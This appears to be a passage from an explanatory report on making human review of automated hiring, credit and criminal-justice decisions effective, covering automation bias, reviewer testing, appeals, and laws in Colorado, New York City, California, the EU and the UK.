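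Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, agrees that reviewers carry responsibility without power, and adds that a company with enough reviewers to judge every case properly would not need automation, because the reviewers could make the decisions themselves. This argument is persuasive when a recruiter has 1,700 rejections to confirm. It applies less to the college, where officers reviewed every application anyway and used the scores to direct their attention.

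Green's claim that reviewers can't do the job is less secure than the argument about blame. Many of the experiments behind the claim tested people who had little or no information beyond the tool's own inputs, though Green acknowledges the hotline study as an exception. The argument about blame doesn't depend on those experiments, because even if reviewers caught most errors, an agency could still hold them responsible for the rest.

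Green would keep people involved in decisions but require an agency to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that its form of review works, and get approval after public comment before using it. The mixed findings support this requirement, because an agency can't assume that its own staff will do as well as the hotline workers.

### What review can still do

One reply to Green is that review catches gross errors even if it misses subtle ones. Suppose software misreads a start date of 2012 as 2021 and rejects an applicant for a nine-year gap. Anyone who opens the résumé can see the mistake. The best evidence for this reply is the hotline study, in which workers departed more often from scores that were wrong. Lee and colleagues also describe a study of the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white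 children's cases were selected for investigation, and workers reduced it to 9%. That result doesn't show that each change they made was right.

The forecasting and hiring experiments are weak evidence against this reply because they tested errors that participants could hardly see. But in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%) in Wilson's data, participants chose the candidate who plainly lacked the qualifications, although the AI never recommended that person. The researchers discarded those rounds because the choice suggested that the participant wasn't paying attention. An employer can't discard inattentive reviewers' decisions in the same way, so some gross errors will get through too.

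The other reply is that a reviewer gives people someone to appeal to. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy. Sele and Chugunova's participants seem to have wanted something similar. When asked whether a person should stay involved in important decisions, they gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), even though people's changes had made the forecasts slightly worse.

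The experiments don't test the value of an appeal, because no applicant or defendant could speak to the reviewer. An appeal could give the reviewer the kind of information that the forecasters in Zurich lacked, such as the reason for Maria's employment gap.

Green objects that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. Even a justified complaint may change nothing. Glenn Rodríguez complained about his COMPAS score, but it was still uncorrected when he went back before the parole board.

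## Setting up a review that can change the outcome

People can appeal only after they notice a mistake, and an employee who signs off on hundreds of outputs a day is unlikely to notice it for them. Whether a review changes anything depends mostly on choices the organization makes beforehand.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 job applications. Its tool rejects 8,000 of them, including 400 from people who could have done the job well. The company doesn't know how many of the rejections were mistakes, or which ones.

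### Whether to use a tool at all

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue against trusting a whole class of tools. The class is software that learns from data to predict a person's future and then decides, on the strength of that prediction, whether to hire, lend to or release the person. They list seven recurring flaws, including these:

- A correct prediction may not lead to the right decision. A score can show that a defendant will probably miss court without showing whether jail or a text-message reminder is the better response.
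- The data often measure the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The people in the data differ from the people the tool will judge. The Dutch probation service's OxRec, for example, came from data on Swedish prisoners.
- Lives are hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams used thousands of facts about families to predict outcomes such as a child's grades at 15. The best models predicted poorly and barely beat a formula with four inputs.
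- A real chance to contest a decision takes staff time, which eats into the savings that justified the tool.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such a tool before anyone relies on it.

The main reply to this objection is that people who make these decisions also predict from the same imperfect evidence, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study predicted worse than a simple score. The objection is therefore weaker where somebody has to choose among thousands of people anyway, and strongest where an organization can avoid predicting. For example, a court can send reminders to every defendant, and a college can set grants by family income.

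A lottery also avoids prediction, but it can exclude more qualified people than the tool does. Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 applicants who pass the company's tool could do the job. Adding the 400 it wrongly rejected gives 2,000 qualified people among the 10,000 applicants. If the company drew 2,000 names at random instead, it would exclude about 1,600 qualified people. A lottery makes more sense among applicants close to the cut-off, because the small differences between their scores don't mean much.

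The law rarely settles this first choice. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, but the ban probably doesn't cover a tool that relies on a criminal record. Canada told its federal agencies to have a person make the final decision when a system is high-risk, according to Green. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required impact assessments, risk-management programs and reasonable care, but the law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that the state repealed it in May 2026 and replaced it with a law that includes none of these requirements.

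A company in Colorado can therefore adopt a tool without writing down why. It should still write a page stating what the tool predicts, what the company would do without it, and what test result would make the company stop using it. If the company doesn't choose that result beforehand, people tend to explain away bad results once the tool is running.

### Checks before launch

An organization can't test a tool it doesn't know about. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) that individual recruiters may use public tools such as ChatGPT on their own. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that Colorado's interim draft rules also made an employer responsible for an AI shortlist that a staffing firm supplied. The first step is therefore to list every tool that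 contributes to a decision, including tools that belong to others.

Reviewers can then use three kinds of test to find different faults. Reading the rules and working a few cases by hand would have exposed the age limit alleged at iTutorGroup and the swapped formulas in OxRec. Submitting paired applications that differ in one detail reveals hidden conditions. Comparing results by group reveals disparate impact, which can't be seen in a single file.

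Pass rates for different groups can look acceptable even when most of the errors affect one group. Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants are women, and the tool passes 1,100 men and 900 women. The pass rates are 22% and 18%, a ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the common US rule of thumb that the ratio should be at least 0.8. But 280 of the 400 wrongly rejected applicants could still be women. To find out, someone has to read a sample of rejected files from each group and judge who was qualified.

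New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, including ratios that compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law doesn't require the employer to correct a disparity the audit finds, and the audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so an age limit could go unnoticed.

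The city's rules also leave many tools out. They cover a score only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules cover its tool. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers that consider themselves exempt don't publish audits either.

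New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and when auditors phoned the city's helpline about such tools, three-quarters of their test calls were misdirected. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. A system that relies on complaints will receive few, since most applicants don't know that a tool scored them.

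Elsewhere the pressure to test comes mostly from discrimination law. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have let courts consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, which gives the employer a reason to run tests and keep the results. National Law Review explains that in Colorado both the employer and the vendor can be liable for discrimination, and a contract can't shift that responsibility. From January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* will also require vendors to give customers a statement of a tool's known limits and instructions for reviewing its output. An employer should ask for both before signing a contract.

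The EU's AI Act will require much more testing of "high-risk" systems, including software for analyzing CVs, evaluating exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products. The human oversight duty is also postponed.

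Comparing results by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The amendment widens the legal basis for processing data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which helps anyone who wants to test now.

### Which outcomes need a person first

Before the rejection emails go out, the company can have a recruiter review all 8,000 rejections or only some of them. The table assumes that a file takes three minutes to read, that the recruiter spots half of the wrong rejections, and that half of the 400 wrongly rejected applicants are among the 1,000 just below the cut-off.

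| What a recruiter reads first | Files | Hours | Wrong rejections covered | Found | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rejection | 8,000 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| The 1,000 just below the cut-off | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| A random tenth | 800 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 380 |

Reading every rejection corrects the most mistakes, but it takes one person ten working weeks, and people who read 8,000 files in a row will probably start to skim. Reading the borderline files takes only ten hours more than reading the random tenth and finds five times as many mistakes. But it misses gross errors. An applicant whose dates the software misreads may land at the bottom of the list, and a knock-out rule rejects people without scoring them.

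Of the three readings, only the random tenth takes little work and is representative of all 8,000 rejections, so it can show what is going wrong across all of them. It looks like the worst choice if the company corrects only the files it has read, because the company would find 20 mistakes and leave 380.

Suppose 12 of the 20 applicants lost points for an employment gap spent caring for a relative. If the same share holds for the rest, the gap rule caused about 240 of the 400 wrong rejections. The company can change the rule and run all the applications again, which would correct those 240. The recruiter has already found the other 8 of the 20, so about 152 mistakes would remain. The new rule will also let through some people who can't do the job, so somebody should read a sample of the newly accepted files before the company adopts it.

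A sensible plan for this company is therefore to read the borderline files and a smaller random sample of the rest before sending the emails. Two recruiters could finish 60 hours of reading in four working days.

Having a person read every case makes more sense when there are few cases and a mistake does lasting harm. A parole board that denies someone release because of a risk score can't give back the extra years in prison. The outcome that needs human review may also be the lenient one, such as a low risk rating from VioGén, Spain's system for assessing domestic violence risk.

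Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online credit refusals and automated recruiting as examples. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

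If a recruiter read a random tenth of the company's 8,000 rejections, the other 7,200 would still be solely automated decisions. The company might rely on the contract exception for those. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist.

The Court of Justice of the EU widened the test in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to answer for the score, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the lender could not explain how the score was produced.

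The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor whose grades determine which files a recruiter opens, much as the agent theory does in *Mobley v. Workday*. The judgment concerned credit, so how far it extends to hiring is less certain. Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed wording under which the contract exception could apply even if a person could have made the decision. That proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026.

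The UK has moved further from the EU's starting point with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act generally allows solely automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

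No general rule in California, Colorado or New York City requires a person to review a private employer's rejection before it takes effect. California's new rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 1, 2027, instead require a business to offer either a way to opt out of the tool or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for tools that only assess someone's ability to perform in a job or course and do so without unlawful discrimination. Maria Novak's employer might not qualify, because her score predicts whether she will stay a year, which is arguably different from her ability to do the job.

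Most of these laws do not cover courts and prisons. Colorado's law lists jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential government services as covered fields, but not sentencing or parole. In the EU, a separate directive restricts solely automated decisions by police and prisons.

### Authority, time and evidence

A reviewer needs the power to change the outcome in the case at hand, and a way to report a faulty rule to someone who can fix it. The organization also has to decide how difficult to make an override. Requiring a supervisor's signature may stop careless changes, but it also makes agreement the easier option. Requiring written reasons only for disagreement, as the Dutch probation service did, has the same effect. It is fairer to ask for a one-line reason for every disagreement and for at least a random share of agreements.

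The time allowed for each file should depend on what the reviewer has to do. Three minutes is enough to read a form and notice an odd date, but not to phone an applicant. If one in 20 of the 800 sampled files raises a question that only the applicant can answer, and each call takes 15 minutes, the company needs another 10 hours of reviewer time.

Evidence matters most, because a reviewer who has only the tool's inputs must predict better than the tool to improve on its decision. The file should contain the original application, the reasons for the score and a way to contact the applicant. The company must also decide when to show the score. A reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the score is not anchored to it, and the company gets a record of what its staff would have decided without the tool. However, the reviewer then doesn't know which part of the file to examine. Showing the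 disputed facts first, such as "gap of eight months", and the score afterward avoids most of that problem.

Laws describe a good reviewer in similar terms but attach different consequences to having one:

| Law | Human involvement that counts | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Under regulators' guidelines, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision who considers all the relevant data | Article 22 no longer applies |
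| AI Act (EU) | A trained overseer with authority and support, who can interpret, disregard or stop the system | Nothing; the duty applies to high-risk systems anyway, from December 2027 |
| UK law | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | The rules on solely automated decisions no longer apply |
| California | A person who knows how to use the output, analyzes it with other relevant information, and can change the decision | The tool falls outside the rules |
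| Colorado | Independent analysis of substantial other information, with enough time, authority and expertise | The employer may be able to show that the output did not influence the decision |
| New York City | No standard for the reviewer; what matters is how much weight the score carries | The audit duty may not apply |

A recruiter who confirms 1,700 rejections in a day would fail the tests in the EU, the UK and California, because 15 seconds per rejection is too short to weigh anything besides the score. But in all three places, the organization itself first judges whether its review is meaningful, and it has fewer duties if it decides that it is. UK employers who spoke to the Information Commissioner's Office often wrongly decided that their reviews were meaningful.

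Colorado removes much of that incentive. Its law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, points out that having a person review every output doesn't by itself exempt a company. Rules that the state's Department of Law adopted on November 19, 2026, go further and put the burden of proof on the employer. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), by the recruiting writer Staney, quotes the rules, which presume that a score or ranking had an influence if the employer reviews it before or during the decision.

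An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about how the person decided. In the rules' example, the employer can probably do this if the hiring manager interviews every candidate and reviews their work samples as well as their AI scores. It cannot if the manager hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else. Colorado's test is therefore the hardest of the six to satisfy with paperwork alone.

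The rules also accept an employer's decision that differs from the tool's output as one kind of evidence, but an employer could make a few token overrides just for its records.

The AI Act's oversight duty has a different weakness. Developers will have to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but in the European Commission's own experiment, warning people about a discriminatory tool made no measurable difference. To find out whether its reviewers can resist bad recommendations, an employer has to test them with deliberately bad ones.

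### Testing the reviewer

The company can test the recruiter by mixing invented applications with known answers into the ordinary files, much as airports test screeners by inserting false images of weapons into baggage scans. Some applications should contain the gross errors that software makes, such as a misread date. Others should need a phone call or careful reading, as Maria's gap did. The company should also include correct rejections, because otherwise a reviewer could catch every planted mistake by reversing every rejection.

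A handful of planted errors is too few to measure how often a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 5 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Catching 20 out of 40 narrows the range to 35–65%. A test with 40 planted errors and 100 correct rejections takes seven hours at three minutes a file, and the company can spread it over several months.

The recruiter found 20 wrong rejections in a random tenth, which suggests 200 among all 8,000. But if the recruiter caught only half of the planted errors, a better estimate is 400.

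The test also shows whether the review does more good than harm. The random tenth contains about 760 correct rejections. If the recruiter wrongly reverses 3% of them, that adds 23 new mistakes, more than the 20 corrected. In general, a review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Here *e* is the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. If *e* is 5% and *c* is 50%, review reduces errors only if *w* stays below about 2.6%. For the same *c*, this limit is lower when the tool is more accurate, so the reviewer must be more careful not to change correct outputs.

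Rejecting a suitable applicant does more harm than inviting an unsuitable one, because the rejected applicant loses the chance of a job, while a needless interview takes an hour. The company could reasonably accept several such interviews for each wrong rejection it corrects. A court would need a stricter standard for an override that keeps someone in jail.

Planted errors test only the mistakes that somebody thought to invent. Two other methods help to fill the gap:

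- A second reviewer reads some of the same files without seeing the first one's decisions. Frequent disagreement means that at least one of them is unreliable, though two people can also share a blind spot.
- The company interviews some of the people it would have rejected. At a 5% error rate, 200 randomly chosen interviews would turn up only about 10 wrong rejections. Just below the cut-off, where one file in five is wrong in this example, 50 interviews would find as many.

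Interviews come closest to showing who was qualified, because they partly avoid the selective labels problem. They are practical in hiring, but a court can't release dangerous defendants just to test a tool.

The company should also log who made each ordinary override, in which direction and why, and count the results by group. The reasons matter more than the total. If nine recruiters independently write "was caring for a parent", the company has found a bad rule. The Dutch probation service missed a similar chance with OxRec.

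None of the laws in the table requires planted errors, but some require records that would support such a test. For at least three years, Colorado companies must keep records showing that they complied with the law. An August 2026 draft of the state's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), listed what to keep about each review that a person requests. The list included the reviewer's training, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written justification for the result. An auditor could use the timestamps to identify a review that took 15 seconds.

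If reviewers fail the test, the company can give them more time or better evidence and test them again. If they still fail, it should stop counting their sign-off as a safeguard and decide whether the tool is accurate enough to use without one.

### Notice, reasons and an appeal

An organization can tell people about a tool before using it, after a bad outcome, or both. Early notice lets applicants explain a gap in their résumé before the software scores it. But people see many notices and ignore most of them, so they are more likely to read one that arrives with a rejection.

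California's rules require a business to explain beforehand how the tool works, what role a person plays and how to opt out. Colorado requires only a prominent general notice in advance, but the business must provide the details within 30 days of a bad outcome. New York City employers have to tell candidates about a covered tool at least 10 business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

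A reason is useful if the person can act on it. "We have chosen other candidates" gives Maria nothing to dispute, while "your score fell below our cut-off mainly because of an eight-month employment gap" lets her reply that she was caring for her father. Colorado's August draft rejected references to a company's internal standards as too vague. It required the company to disclose any score it had used and any factor that led to an automatic denial, which would cover knock-out rules.

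The same draft included a sample notice for a college that awards a student half of the tuition. It reads, "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The student can't tell from this whether someone studied the file for ten minutes or clicked "confirm". It would be more honest to state what the reviewer did, such as checking the income figure against the family's bank statements.

EU law can require more detail. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. If the credit agency claims that the details are a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against the customer's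 rights, so the agency can't simply withhold them as COMPAS's developer did in Wisconsin.

Correcting data and reviewing a decision are separate remedies, and Maria needs the review. Colorado lets people correct inaccurate personal data but not opinions, predictions or scores. Her form accurately showed an eight-month gap, and she wants somebody to consider the reason for it.

Colorado's law gives her the right to ask for that "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the adopted rules, a company that refuses a request as commercially unreasonable must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not default to the tool's output or use AI to assist in the review.

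The August draft shows how such a review could still achieve little. In one example, a customer asks for a review after a shop refuses them a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and need not look further. A review like this would catch OxRec's swapped formulas but would not help Maria, because the software applied her company's formula correctly. Elsewhere, the draft directs reviewers to consider new evidence when a tool lacked important information, and an employer should treat an unexplained gap as missing information of this kind.

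Timing can also make an appeal pointless. According to Staney, the adopted rules give a company 30 days to send its explanation, 10 days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days to complete the review. If the company uses all the time it has, an applicant who requests a review on the day the explanation arrives gets an answer 75 days after the rejection. Maria's company could have filled its last post within five weeks. The August draft would have required companies to pause the outcome during a review where possible. Even without such a rule, an employer can explain the rejection in the first email, give people a week to respond and keep a few interview slots open until then.

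Businesses consider the requirements too heavy. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that Colorado has published no estimate of the compliance costs, and asks for at least 12 months to prepare after the final rules come out. If that isn't possible, the Chamber would start with the most important duties, such as meaningful human review.

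The time needed for reviews depends heavily on how many applicants request one. If 5% of the 8,000 rejected applicants asked and each review took 30 minutes, the company would need 200 hours, half the time it would take to read every rejection. But those who ask may include few of the people with the strongest cases. Suppose one in ten of the 380 wrongly rejected applicants whom the random sample missed requests a review, and the reviewer corrects three-quarters of those cases. That would correct about 28 wrongful rejections and leave about 350, so appeals can't replace the earlier checks.

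The privacy group EPIC criticizes Colorado's law because it exempts many industries and doesn't let individuals sue over violations. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the office generally has to give a company 60 days to fix a problem first. The AI company xAI has challenged the law. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion. The law still takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the court blocks it.

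Whatever the law requires, an appeal should have a named person responsible for the result and a deadline for the organization to correct the record. Glenn Rodríguez's complaint about his COMPAS score apparently had neither. After each successful appeal, the organization should also look for other people with the same problem. If Maria wins hers, the company can list every applicant who lost points for a gap, read the applications of those who fell below the cut-off as a result, and call them before it fills the posts.
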